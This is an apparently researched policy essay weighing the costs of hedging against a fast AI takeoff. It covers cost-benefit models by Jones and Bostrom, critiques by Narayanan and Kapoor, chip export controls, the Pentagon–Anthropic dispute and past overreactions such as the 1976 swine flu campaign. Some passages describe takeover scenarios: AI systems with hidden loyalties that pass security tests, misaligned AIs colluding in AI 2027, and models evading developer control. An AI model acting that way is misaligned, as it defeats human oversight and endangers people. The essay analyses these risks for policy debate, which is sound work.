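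One way around the problem is for governments to build the ability to act without yet acting. Winter and Bullock, in *Radical Optionality*, warn that a government that regulates AI too early may stifle innovation or lock in badly designed rules, while one that regulates too late may no longer be able to do anything meaningful. They want governments to make a radical effort to keep as many options open as possible. They assume, without trying to prove it, that transformative AI is possible. Money spent on expertise can't be recovered, but it is a small cost compared with that of a ban, and it doesn't restrict companies in the meantime.

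### Growth against the risk of extinction

How much a delay costs depends on how good AI would have been. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford University, estimated how large a risk of extinction would be worth taking for the sake of faster growth. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, a working paper that appeared in a journal the following year, assumes that AI raises economic growth to 10 percent a year, five times the American average, but brings a fixed annual risk that everyone dies. He values a year of life at about six times annual consumption, since American agencies' figures imply roughly $250,000 for a year of life and people consume about $40,000. It is worth running the AI for another year as long as

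annual risk × value of a year of life ≤ growth rate,

with the value of life measured in years of consumption. At a risk of 1 percent, the left side starts at 6 percent, so people should use the AI. As they get richer, an extra dollar matters less to them and staying alive matters more, and when the value of a year of life reaches ten years' consumption they should stop. At a risk of 2 percent, the left side starts at 12 percent and they should never begin. Jones describes both risk figures as made up for illustration.

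When to stop depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value, which economists measure with a number called γ. If γ is 1, doubling a person's consumption always adds the same amount of welfare. If γ is 2 or more, welfare has an upper limit. The paper's second model replaces the annual risk with a single risk taken when people adopt the AI, and gives the largest risk worth accepting.

| γ | Years of use at 1% annual risk | Total risk taken | Largest one-time risk worth taking | The same, if AI also halves death rates |
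|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (1.01 in the last two columns) | 40 | 33% | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.5 | 4% | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 2.4 | 2% | 1.9% | 26.5% |

If γ is 2, infinite consumption raises the largest acceptable risk only from 4.9 to 7.1 percent, because people can enjoy only so much wealth. Longer lives make a much bigger difference, since Jones measures them in the same units as the lives at risk. With consumption still infinite and γ still 2, almost eliminating the discount on future welfare lowers the largest acceptable risk to 3.1 percent if AI does not reduce death rates, but raises it to 91 percent if AI halves them.

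The risk in the table is the chance of extinction if powerful AI arrives, not the probability p of a fast takeoff. On these figures, someone who thinks a takeoff is unlikely but expects half of all takeoffs to kill everyone should refuse one in almost every case. Jones also points out that the benefits and risks are correlated, because an AI that could transform living standards might also be able to kill everyone. The largest losses from delay therefore occur in the same futures as the largest dangers, whereas a delay sacrifices only ordinary growth if AI is normal.

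Jones does not model learning, which gives waiting its value in Arrow and Fisher's argument. He notes that it may be optimal to delay until further work can no longer lower the risk. Houlden added the option of pausing in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk': An Extension for EAs*. In August 2025 he reported that an error in his code had produced wrong results for the best length of pause, and that some pauses were worthwhile in the corrected results. Jones's planner also treats a 10 percent chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 10 percent of people. Many people think extinction is worse and would accept less risk than the table allows.

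### How much to spend on reducing the risk

If AI is coming anyway, a government can still pay to make it safer. Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from COVID-19, when Americans gave up nearly 4 percent of a year's GDP in response to a disease that killed about 0.3 percent of those at risk. His baseline assumes a 1 percent risk of extinction within ten years. Spending could remove at most half of that risk, and spending a full year's GDP would lower it to 0.75 percent. Counting only people alive today, he calculates that the best policy is spending 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67 percent. Across 10 million simulations with varied assumptions, the best share averages 8.1 percent of GDP, but in a third of them it is zero, because the risk is low or spending does little to reduce it.

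The baseline in this version, dated March 2025, seems inconsistent with Jones's own valuation of life. Spending 15.8 percent of GDP for ten years costs almost 1.6 years of GDP, or about $134,000 per person. Jones values removing a full percentage point of risk at $100,000 per person, so the third of a point that this spending removes is worth about $33,000. The model appears to include the effect of ten years of spending but the cost of only one. With the whole cost included, and given his baseline assumptions about effectiveness, even the first dollar pays for itself only if the risk is above about 2.4 percent. A survey of AI researchers that Jones cites found median estimates of 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. Large spending could still be justified if those figures apply to the coming decade, but his baseline of 1 percent does not support it.

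In *Longtermism's Limited Role*, Shulman and Thornley argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies governments spending much more on catastrophic risks than they do now. They avoid arguments that count all future generations, because those would demand extreme sacrifices from people alive today, and democratic governments could not adopt such a policy. Their approach keeps the loss L finite, as the break-even condition requires.

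### Bostrom on when to launch superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* helped make AI risk a public issue, now argues that long delays in launching superintelligence are usually a mistake for people alive today. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom 2026) compares the launch to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and Bostrom assumes that a well-behaved superintelligence could hold everyone's risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old. People would then have about 1,400 years left on average, compared with 40 now. If the only choice is to launch now or never, launching increases life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33 percent.

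The case for waiting is that safety research may lower the risk. Let p₀ be the risk today, and let r be the continuous rate at which research reduces it. Let m₀ be the present annual death rate, 1/40, and m₁ the rate after a successful launch, 1/1400. Expected years of life are highest with a delay of

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)],

or with no delay if the expression in square brackets is 1 or less. The formula gives these delays:

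| Risk today | Risk falls 1% a year | Falls 10% a year | Falls 50% a year | Falls 90% a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | None | None | 7 months | 8 months |
| 20% | None | 8 months | 2.6 years | 1.3 years |
| 50% | None | 9.4 years | 3.9 years | 1.7 years |

The longest delays are justified when research progresses at a moderate pace. If it makes little progress, waiting is pointless, and if it progresses rapidly, a short wait is enough. Discounting future years usually lengthens the justified delay, as does allowing for people's reluctance to gamble with their lives.

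Bostrom expects safety research to go fastest just after developers have a system capable of superintelligence, because they can then study the system itself. He therefore recommends moving quickly until that point and then pausing, often for months or a few years. He also adds tests to his model, where a system with a 30 percent chance of causing catastrophe fails each test 30 percent of the time. The best policy is then to launch early if the system keeps passing and wait longer if it doesn't. The government in the example behaves the same way when it learns the truth, but Bostrom's tests are much less informative and usually cannot distinguish a 10 percent risk from a 20 percent one.

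All this assumes that superintelligence would extend life enormously and that only people now alive count. Critics of a resilience-first policy need not share either assumption. When Bostrom introduced *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong, he stressed that he had set aside the view that preventing extinction matters most. Commenters objected that ordinary people also want their children to be happy and the world to continue. The reply in the discussion was that concern for children favours later dates for superintelligence, while concern for parents favours earlier ones.

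Bostrom also explains how a pause could become permanent. When the planned launch date arrives, people may decide to wait, and they may do the same at every later date. Even if their preferences are consistent over time, the people in charge may always be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades, and by then others like them will have taken their place. He thinks this is most likely under a tightly enforced international ban, because AI development could not continue elsewhere. The risk is much lower when a company uses its lead to take extra precautions, since its pause ends when a competitor catches up. But Bostrom puts present leads at a few months, so such a pause also gives researchers the least time to learn.

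## What hedging costs if AI turns out to be normal

Bostrom and Jones measure the harm of holding AI back in lost years of life and lost growth. Narayanan and Kapoor instead object that nonproliferation would leave a society less safe, even if it delayed no useful product. If they are right, premise 4 of the argument from unequal costs, that we lose little by hedging if AI turns out to be normal, is false for the measures in dispute.

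The break-even condition for a hedge is p > (C + H) / (eL). Critics can argue that the hedge's cost C or expected side harm H is higher than assumed, or that e, the share of the loss it removes, is lower. Narayanan and Kapoor make all three kinds of objection, but few of their objections apply to every hedge.

### Enforcement and the nuclear comparison

People often compare AI to nuclear weapons, whose spread governments have slowed. In their reply to Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan write that this took a treaty, an international inspectorate, decades of diplomacy, continuing investment and even military confrontation. They think the approach was enforceable only because a bomb needs enriched uranium. The core techniques for building AI are public, and in their original essay they add that inspecting data centres becomes less practical as training gets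 cheaper. States can afford even the best models, so limiting their spread would need international coordination on a scale nobody has achieved.

The comparison holds better than they acknowledge for the largest models, because these models still need huge numbers of advanced chips. A developer loses control of a model's weights once it publishes them, but export controls can still work at the right chokepoints, as Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*.

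The American record on chip export controls is poor. In December 2025, after months of lobbying by Nvidia's chief executive, the US government agreed to let the company sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers. By 11 May 2026 the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). None had shipped as of May, and Nvidia says it has since halted H200 shipments to China. Chinese developers could also rent restricted chips in data centres abroad, and the department addressed this loophole only on 16 November. A week later it blacklisted Megaspeed, a Singapore company accused of helping to get restricted chips into China. The department had passed its own smuggling investigation to the Justice Department about a year earlier.

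Much of this happened because the government chose to approve the sales. But a hedge has to work as governments actually implement it, so a control that officials relax under lobbying has a low e, whatever it could have achieved in theory.

Other leaks don't involve chips. According to Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems*, a House investigation alleges that Chinese developers used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect the outputs of American models and train their own models on them, a technique called distillation. To stop this, a government would have to limit who may use American models. Kapoor and Narayanan likewise argue that real enforcement would have to cover paid access over the internet as well as open-weight models.

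These objections apply to nonproliferation as a way to keep a capability from criminals and hostile states. They are weaker if the aim is to govern the companies in which a takeoff could begin, because a company that spends billions of dollars on data centres can't easily ignore a licensing law, as a criminal can.

### Monocultures, prices and safety research

Limits on who may build AI leave more of society depending on the same few models, so a flaw in one model carries over to every product built on it. In their first essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of the worms of the 2000s, self-spreading programs that exploited the dominance of Microsoft Windows. They add that a policy with one line of defence is brittle, because it could fail if someone leaked a model's weights, an alignment technique stopped working, or an adversary learned to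 train its own models.

Alexander meant his example of banks and cryptocurrencies to show that scattered control slows a state's response. In his reply for the AI Futures Project, he adds that Narayanan and Kapoor come close to defending freedom on the ground that it helps the state plan centrally, which he does not count among freedom's benefits. But the two sides are describing different properties. A country with five large banks can freeze a terrorist's accounts quickly, but can also lose a large part of its payments system when one bank's software fails. Fewer models would probably make AI easier to govern but its failures larger. Ease of governing matters more if a government could stop the danger by giving orders.

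A ban on open-weight models would harm competition the most. Any company with servers can host a published model, so competition among hosts pushes prices towards the cost of computing, as the Manhattan Institute, a free-market think tank, points out in *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. Chinese laboratories are now the default source of such models, and American companies including Airbnb and DoorDash have used them. An American ban on publishing weights would bind American developers and leave the Chinese models online. If AI turns out to be normal, the country would pay higher prices and get little protection in return. The Manhattan Institute also cites independent tests in which Chinese models were much easier to hijack or jailbreak than American ones, so the ban might push users towards less secure products.

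American officials have not gone that far. They have considered making companies disclose which Chinese models they use, but have not imposed restrictions, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. The chairmen of the two House committees that investigated Chinese models want to keep them out of federal systems and the sensitive parts of critical infrastructure. Congress has advanced a bill to promote American open models, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI* (2026).

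Alexander denies that the safety camp wants to ban open models and spare the companies. He notes that most attempts to regulate AI for safety have included exemptions to protect open-source projects, and that rules for large companies indirectly help those projects compete. This is a fair reply to the charge about motives. But the exemptions would have to end when open models approached the danger threshold, and the objection about prices would then apply in full.

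Narayanan and Kapoor also worry that if only a few companies can build the best models, only their employees will have the deep access that safety research needs. A government could reduce this problem by requiring companies to admit outsiders, and a bill described below would make developers accept independent evaluations. But evaluators would still have to follow the terms of an agreement, whereas researchers can examine a model's internals without permission if its weights are published.

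### Attention to defences nearer the harm

Narayanan and Kapoor fear that nonproliferation draws effort away from the places where attacks happen. They argue that bioterrorism is no more an AI risk than an internet risk, because information about bioweapons is already online. Whatever stops terrorists from getting dangerous materials, they add, will also stop terrorists who use AI. Governments have long spent too little on dangers such as pandemics. Narayanan and Kapoor would welcome AI as a reason to spend more on them, but not as a reason to divert money to AI-specific measures. They also warn that if developers train their models to refuse to look for software flaws, defenders will lose a tool that determined attackers will still have, because they will train their own models.

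The restricted releases of 2026 partly answer the last point. Project Glasswing gave defenders access to Mythos Preview first, so the restriction worked in their favour. Kapoor and Narayanan call the programme important but insufficient. Their criticism is fair, because it did not mainly serve the schools, hospitals and small agencies that they consider most exposed. A restricted release also helps defenders only until open-weight models catch up, which takes months.

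The American experience does not support the claim that nonproliferation draws attention away from resilience. In May 2026 the United States had no licensing regime for AI models, and by Kapoor and Narayanan's own account it had done little for resilience either. There is no sign that the government put the effort it saved on licensing into resilience measures such as protecting hospitals.

Alexander objects that downstream defences do not protect against misaligned AI in any case, because defensive AI helps only if it is on the defender's side. In the worse ending of *AI 2027*, the United States and China each rely on a misaligned AI for protection against the other's, and the two systems strike a deal with each other. He grants that defence might be possible if some AI systems were aligned and others were not.

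### Whether control would keep tightening

Kapoor and Narayanan expect nonproliferation to get stricter over time. If a restriction delays proliferation by only a few months, a government that wants a longer delay has to restrict open-weight models, then access to closed ones, and then perhaps what researchers may publish and where they may work. Governments built the nuclear regime once, but AI will not be the last digital technology with dangerous uses. Each new one could bring a demand for similar restrictions, which would permanently expand what the state may forbid citizens to build, publish and study.

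The historical evidence is mixed. The FBI's surveillance powers grew after terrorists began using dynamite. But the bill that Senator Dianne Feinstein introduced after the Oklahoma City bombing of 1995 was narrowed before it passed. Its first draft would have criminalised putting any description of bomb-making on the internet, while the final version covered only people who knowingly aided a crime. American governments also eventually dropped their controls on encryption.

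Suppose a modest restriction costs 1 and removes 40 percent of a loss of 100, as in the earlier example, but has a 10 percent chance of growing into a regime that does 20 in harm. H is then 2, and the break-even probability rises from 2.5 to 7.5 percent. If the chance of growth is 50 percent, the break-even probability is 27.5 percent. Someone who accepts that a measure is harmless in itself can therefore still reject it for what it might become, but only by claiming that this growth is fairly likely.

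American AI bills did not grow steadily harsher in 2026. In July, days after the attack on Hugging Face, House members proposed letting the government shut down or restrict risky models (Baeza Garcia 2026, *House AI 'Kill Switch' bill unveiled after OpenAI hack*). In September, Senate negotiators wanted a legal duty of care for AI companies and government power to block unsafe models (Stan 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*).

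A bill reported in October was narrower. According to Mehr News Agency's *تلاش آنتروپیک برای دخالت در قانونگذاری هوش مصنوعی*, which relays Reuters and Politico, it would let the government stop a model only for a foreseeable and imminent danger of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 deaths or injuries. The danger would have to come from biological weapons, a cyberattack or a model that evades its developer's controls. The Commerce Department would need a judge's approval to suspend a model. These are competing proposals, so they don't show how a law would develop once it was in force, but in them legislators do specify limits on government intervention, as Kapoor and Narayanan ask.

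### The three marks of an extraordinary intervention

Kapoor and Narayanan want a higher bar for a measure the more of these three features it has: it acts on anticipated harm, it burdens people not directly responsible, and it bypasses normal procedure. Acting on anticipated harm is more extraordinary when a less restrictive alternative exists, such as investing in resilience. A government burdens people who are not responsible when, for example, it restricts a company because criminals might misuse the company's product. Governments can bypass normal procedure through emergency declarations and executive orders.

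They do not score a list of measures, but by their definitions some measures from 2026 would come out roughly like this:

| Measure | Anticipated harm | Burden on people not responsible | Bypasses normal process |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public funds for screening DNA orders | Yes | Hardly | No |
| Chip export controls | Yes | Yes | Partly, since officials set the rules |
| Court order to stop a model, as in the October bill | Only if imminent | For misuse, yes; for loss of control, no | No |
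| Law that licenses every advanced model | Yes | For misuse, yes; for loss of control, no | No |
| General ban on open-weight models | Yes | Yes | Depends on how it is made |

The split entries matter for the argument from unequal costs. Kapoor and Narayanan assigned their marks with misuse in mind, where the wrongdoer is someone other than the developer. If a company's own system escapes its control, the company is directly responsible, so the second mark does not apply to a rule about how the company tests and contains that system.

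The third mark favours acting early. A legislature can pass a law in advance through the normal process, but if it waits until a takeoff has begun, it will probably have time only for emergency powers. Kapoor and Narayanan's warning about governments that neglect resilience applies equally to governments that refuse to legislate for an emergency.

### Reasons that citizens could not reasonably reject

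Narayanan and Kapoor's most principled objection is that the state should not restrict freedom on grounds that reasonable people can reject, and this would hold even if nonproliferation worked. They think the state's use of power is legitimate only if the state can justify it to the people it binds. They do not know how to measure the harm of breaking this principle, so they would not simply add it to C. They cite the fight over California's vetoed safety bill as evidence that people care about the principle. Some opponents were companies protecting themselves, but in Narayanan and Kapoor's experience, many scholars opposed the bill because they thought the government was overstepping its authority based on premises they didn't share.

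Alexander asks whether Narayanan and Kapoor's own concerns pass the test. They want to stop AI from entrenching discrimination and eroding social trust, and reasonable people disagree about whether it will do either. The comparison is a little unfair, since most of the measures they recommend against these harms restrict nobody. But they also support regulating consequential uses of AI, and some of those rules rest on contested forecasts too.

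The principle also largely leaves out people who think the danger is real. Someone who believes that a company's experiment has a 5 percent chance of killing them could reasonably reject a policy that lets the company proceed. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that the state needs more justification for coercing people than for failing to protect them. Many liberals believe this, but states routinely stop people from imposing serious risks on others.

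How much the objection applies to a rule depends on how the rule is justified. A rule that makes sense only if superintelligence is near depends on a belief that many reasonable people reject. After July 2026, however, a rule requiring companies to contain their own test agents could be justified by an attack that had already happened.

### Concentrated power

Nonproliferation deliberately limits powerful AI to a few people, who might abuse it. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought, explains how a very small group, or even one person, could use AI to seize a state. Coups have always needed the cooperation of soldiers and officials, who might refuse, but sufficiently advanced AI could remove this check.

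Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe several ways someone could use AI to seize power. A head of state could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. The head of an AI company could build secret loyalties into systems that later run other people's armies and ministries, and those systems might pass every security test. A few insiders could keep for themselves AI systems with superhuman skill in hacking, strategy, persuasion and weapons design, and use them to accumulate power until nobody could stop them. This last route depends on exclusive access, which nonproliferation tends to increase.

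Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, reaches a similar worry by a different argument. In *AI 2027*, one AI system kills nearly everyone with engineered pathogens. Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, reads the scenario as giving the leading AI almost godlike powers while everyone else's defences barely improve. He thinks better air filtration and ventilation might cut the transmission of airborne disease by a factor of 4, fast passive testing by a factor of 3, and a modest boost to people's immune systems by a factor of 1.5. Together these would cut transmission by a factor of 18, which he estimates would stop even measles from spreading. If the strongest AI can cover the world in factories by 2030, he argues, the second strongest can install lamps and filters in buildings.

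Buterin concludes that defence is hopeless precisely when one actor gets far ahead of everyone else. He therefore thinks it is dangerous to be hostile to open models in general, or to believe that a well-meaning company or country must win the race. Thompson notes that the first country to reach self-improving AI might gain a lasting advantage over its rivals, and Buterin sees such dominance as a source of risk. But his defences assume that nobody has hacked or taken over the local authorities that run them, and he says his case is weaker the sooner superhuman AI arrives.

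Yet Buterin does not oppose hedging. He would rather superintelligence came in ten years than in three, and in thirty rather than ten. He thinks the least intrusive way to slow it down is probably a treaty on the most advanced hardware, provided that armies are not exempt. This is close to Alexander's claim that treaties between states and rules for large companies reduce both the concentration of power and the danger of misaligned AI. The claim holds for a treaty that binds the strongest actors. It is weaker for another of Alexander's examples, a US-Chinese agreement to restrict rogue states' access to chips, because that agreement would not bind the two strongest actors themselves.

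The break-even condition gives a rough limit on how much danger a hedge can add. If a takeoff is 5 percent likely, the effective hedge removes an expected loss of 2 and costs 1. If a lasting seizure of power would be as bad as the takeoff loss of 100, the hedge is no longer worthwhile once it raises the chance of a seizure by more than one percentage point. But the coups that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe require AI far beyond today's, so most of that added risk would fall in futures where a takeoff happens. One percentage point overall is equivalent to about 20 points within those futures. Merging all advanced AI work into one government project might well add that much risk, but it is hard to see how a testing requirement for several competing companies could.

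If AI is normal, concentration would cause harm more slowly, through high prices, surveillance and political influence. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI companies to share their strongest systems with several outside parties and audit models for hidden loyalties, and they want governments to buy critical systems from more than one supplier. These remedies would help in this case too, and none requires publishing a model's weights.

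### The Pentagon and Anthropic

A dispute in 2026 showed how a government can put pressure on a developer. Anthropic insisted on keeping limits on what the American government could do with its models. On 3 March the Secretary of War used two statutes to bar its products from the Pentagon's supply chain. In August a federal court in California ruled against him on one of them. The judge found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and that the supply chain risk designation was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*).

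On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other statute. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the court asked only whether the decision was reasonable, and resolved doubts in the government's favour because national security was at stake. The government's evidence was that Anthropic's model had refused to answer questions from some researchers at one agency, and that the company had said a possible operation would breach its terms of use. The Pentagon feared that people would die if a model refused to cooperate during an operation, and the majority found that fear reasonable.

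In May, Kapoor and Narayanan cited the designation as a worrying case of government control, and it has all three of the features they identify. The Pentagon acted on a possible future refusal, against a company that the majority did not accuse of ill will. It also skipped mandatory statutory procedures, which the court called harmless error, according to Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA*. But the majority denied that the order was related to Anthropic's public advocacy on AI safety. Anthropic has challenged the ruling, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026).

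The case also bears on coups, because a developer's refusal to let its systems do certain things is one of the few obstacles to a coup that would remain if software replaced soldiers and officials. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation* points out that the ruling may let agencies exclude domestic suppliers whose limits on use conflict with what the government says it needs. That possibility gives suppliers a commercial reason to drop such limits.

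Critics of nonproliferation can fairly take the case as a warning, but it doesn't show that rejecting licences would stop a government from pressuring developers, because the Pentagon used existing procurement law. A licence would give the government more leverage, since losing one could shut a company out of the whole market rather than just defence contracts. And if judges deferred to officials on licences as the appeals court deferred to the Pentagon, the October bill's requirement to go before a judge would protect companies less than it appears to.

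### Which hedges the objections reach

A general ban on open-weight models fares worst. One country cannot enforce it on another's developers, it raises prices and closes off research, and it does little at first against a takeoff that begins inside a company. Even with a fairly high estimate of p, a ban is hard to justify while open models trail closed ones. The Manhattan Institute proposes an alternative with fewer drawbacks. American laboratories would publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, each after an independent evaluation of its risks, and in return would get legal protection to cooperate on security.

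There are also strong objections to a single national project and to a licence that officials can refuse at their discretion. Either might considerably reduce the danger of a takeoff, but both give very few people the power to abuse AI or to punish those who build it. Rules that several companies must meet, with published criteria and an appeal to a court that does not simply defer to officials, would avoid much of this problem.

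Chip export controls fall somewhere in between. They have leaked badly and will not keep a given capability from a determined state for long, but they place little burden on ordinary users and may limit how many actors can attempt the largest training runs. Their value as a hedge depends mostly on whether officials enforce them.

The objections barely apply to duties that fall on the few largest developers and concern their own conduct: testing, storing weights securely, reporting incidents, and allowing inspection of models they use internally before release. These duties don't stop anyone from building or publishing a model. If AI is normal, a few rich companies will have paid for some unnecessary paperwork and testing. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves support transparency requirements of this sort, but they have not accepted a power to make a company stop. The October bill meets most of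 their objections to that power by requiring an imminent danger, a stated amount of harm and a judge's consent, although these conditions also mean that the government could act only at the last moment.

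## Precautions that cost more than the danger justified

Most of the costs that Kapoor and Narayanan attribute to restrictions on AI are predictions. Governments have taken expensive precautions against other dangers, some of which never materialised. Researchers have had years or decades to work out what those precautions cost.

### Two tests of overreaction

An overreaction is a precaution that costs more than the danger justified. We can judge this by what people knew at the time or by the outcome. A precaution was an overreaction by the first test if the danger was less likely, on the evidence available then, than the break-even probability. It was an overreaction by the second test if it cost more than the harm it prevented.

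The two tests often give different answers about unlikely disasters. The effective hedge from the earlier example costs 1 and removes 40 percent of a loss of 100. If the danger has a 10 percent chance of appearing, the hedge is a good decision because it saves 4 on average. But nine times out of ten the danger does not appear and the money looks wasted. A government that bought 20 such hedges against unrelated dangers would spend 20, save about 80, and fail the outcome test about 18 times.

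As with fire insurance, one unneeded precaution tells us little about whether a government decided badly, but we can learn more from a long record. If officials repeatedly give dangers a 10 percent chance and only one in a hundred appears, they are overestimating. Judging a decision by the evidence available at the time also has a weakness, because the people who reconstruct that evidence are often the people who made the decision.

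Someone who puts the chance of a fast takeoff at 5 or 10 percent already expects most precautions against it to turn out to be unnecessary. The cases that count most against the argument from unequal costs are therefore those in which governments should have known at the time that the danger didn't justify the precaution.

### Swine flu, 1976

In February 1976 laboratories found a new influenza virus in recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. It resembled the 1918 virus, which had killed 40 to 50 million people. One soldier died, and blood tests showed that the virus had spread to more than 200 recruits. Sencer, who directed the Center for Disease Control (CDC), and Millar, who ran the vaccination campaign, recall the decision to vaccinate in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (2006). They write that nobody under 50 had antibodies to the virus. Manufacturers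 grew vaccine in fertilised hens' eggs and had just finished the next season's supply. If they slaughtered their roosters, as they usually did at that point, they could not resume production for several months.

*The precautionary principle and false alarms*, by Hansen and Tickner, describes several theories that made a pandemic seem likely. Epidemics had struck in 1946, 1957 and 1968, which suggested an 11-year cycle. Under another theory, virulent strains returned every 60 or 70 years. A major epidemic had also followed every new strain.

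Sencer made the argument from unequal costs in his memo of 13 March, writing that the government "can tolerate unnecessary health expenditures better than unnecessary death and illness". Later that month President Gerald Ford announced a campaign to vaccinate the whole population, with a budget of $137 million. The pandemics of 1957 and 1968 had cost the United States about $7 billion and $3.9 billion. If vaccination would have prevented half of such a loss, the campaign would have broken even at a probability of 4 percent for a pandemic like that of 1957 and 7 percent for one like that of 1968. Anyone who believed the theories would have put the probability higher.

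Some evidence suggested that the virus caused mild disease. British researchers injected six volunteers with it, and four developed minor symptoms. A study on monkeys pointed the same way. One member of the CDC's advisory committee proposed making the vaccine and storing it until the virus reappeared. Sencer thought distribution would take too long, and the campaign's later pace supports his concern. It vaccinated 45 million people in ten weeks, and at that pace, reaching all 200 million Americans would have taken 44 weeks. But Hansen and Tickner found that the committee never really discussed stockpiling, which would have cost nearly as much but exposed nobody to side effects until the danger was clearer.

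Krause (2006) writes in *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics* that the 1918 pandemic strongly influenced the decision. Sencer and Millar say the CDC had deliberately played down the comparison with 1918, and that a member of the health secretary's staff raised it in a memo to the White House.

The pandemic never came. Manufacturers had refused to release the vaccine unless the government accepted liability for injuries, which made the public suspect something was wrong with it. Then doctors began to report Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare neurological disease, in vaccinated people. By mid-December the CDC knew of 107 cases, six of them fatal. The disease had struck one in 100,000 to 200,000 vaccinated people and fewer than one in a million unvaccinated people. No field trial could have detected a side effect that rare. The government stopped the campaign on 16 December.

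Judged by its outcome, the 1976 swine flu vaccination campaign was plainly an overreaction, but Hansen and Tickner do not think the decision was obviously wrong on the evidence of the time. Making the vaccine was easy to defend, but injecting millions of people before a second outbreak was harder to justify. Sencer and Millar, who were defending their own work, maintain that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake. Sencer lost his job over the campaign. Yet even they say that the decision to start vaccinating on the basis of the Fort Dix outbreak deserves "serious question and debate".

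### The nuclear shutdowns after Fukushima

In March 2011 a tsunami caused a meltdown at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear plant in Japan. Japan and Germany then shut down reactors that the tsunami had not touched.

Japan's nuclear output fell to zero within 14 months of the Fukushima accident. Utilities imported fossil fuels instead, and electricity prices rose by as much as 38 percent in some regions. In a summary of their research for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Matthew Neidell, Shinsuke Uchida and Marcella Veronesi report that people then used less electricity, particularly in winter, and more of them died in cold weather. In Japan's 21 largest cities, which hold 28 percent of its population, they attribute at least 1,280 deaths between 2011 and 2014 to the higher prices. For the accident itself, they cite a projection of 130 deaths from radiation and an estimate of 1,232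 from the evacuation.

If the rest of the country fared like the cities, about 4,600 people died because of the shutdown. That number should be compared with the deaths the shutdown could have prevented in another accident, since it could not save anyone from the one that had already happened. To save lives on balance, it would have had to prevent more than three accidents as deadly as Fukushima in four years. Even if the next accident had been ten times as deadly, the chance of it happening in those four years without the shutdown would have had to be about one in three. These figures leave out the abandoned towns and the clean-up, and counting them would somewhat weaken the case against the shutdown.

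Researchers do not fully agree on how many deaths Japan's energy-saving campaigns caused, or in which season. Bloomberg News' *Power Conservation May Lead to Higher Mortality Risk, Study Says* reports an estimate of about 7,710 early deaths a year from the campaigns, mostly in summer, when elderly people avoided air conditioning. Neidell and his colleagues found the harm mainly in winter. Heat deaths fell in the prefectures that cut their electricity use the most.

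It made sense to stop Japan's reactors long enough to check their defences against earthquakes and tsunamis, but the case for keeping them closed weakened with each cold winter.

Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors in 2011 and two more by 2017. *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out* (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2020) used a model trained on hourly data to predict how each power plant would have run if the reactors had stayed open. Coal plants and imports replaced most of the lost electricity. The paper put the cost of the phase-out at about $12 billion a year, more than 70 percent of it from deaths caused by air pollution. The Washington Examiner's *German nuclear phaseout is causing 1,100 additional deaths a year* put the number of these deaths at about 1,100 a year. The journal version of the paper (Jarvis, 2022) gives a lower cost of €3 billion to €8 billion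 a year.

People could have judged Germany's nuclear phase-out fairly well in 2011. By then, the world's commercial reactors had run for about 14,500 reactor-years, with two accidents that released large amounts of radiation, Chernobyl and Fukushima. At that rate, ten reactors would have one such accident in about 700 years. The closures cost €3 billion a year, so they would pay off only if an accident cost more than €2 trillion, over ten times what the Japanese government expects to spend on Fukushima. Two accidents are a small sample, and closing reactors also saves money on storing waste. But the gap is so large that the phase-out looks like an overreaction even on the evidence available at the time.

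Even so, 81 percent of Germans supported the nuclear phase-out in a 2015 survey. *Out of phase* (Deschenes, 2022) suggests that people can picture a nuclear accident, especially if they remember Chernobyl, but can't easily trace a death from air pollution to a particular power station.

### Controls on encryption

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. In the 1990s the US government feared that encryption would let criminals communicate beyond the reach of the police, so it restricted the export of encryption software and proposed requiring backdoors, which would let the government read private messages. It also opened a criminal investigation against a programmer under the Arms Export Control Act, as Kapoor and Narayanan recount in their reply to Thompson for the Knight First Amendment Institute. The programmer, Phil Zimmermann, had written the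 email encryption program PGP. Prosecutors dropped the case in 1996 without charging him. Protesters printed the source code of an encryption algorithm on T-shirts. Court rulings and policy changes had removed most of the controls by 2000.
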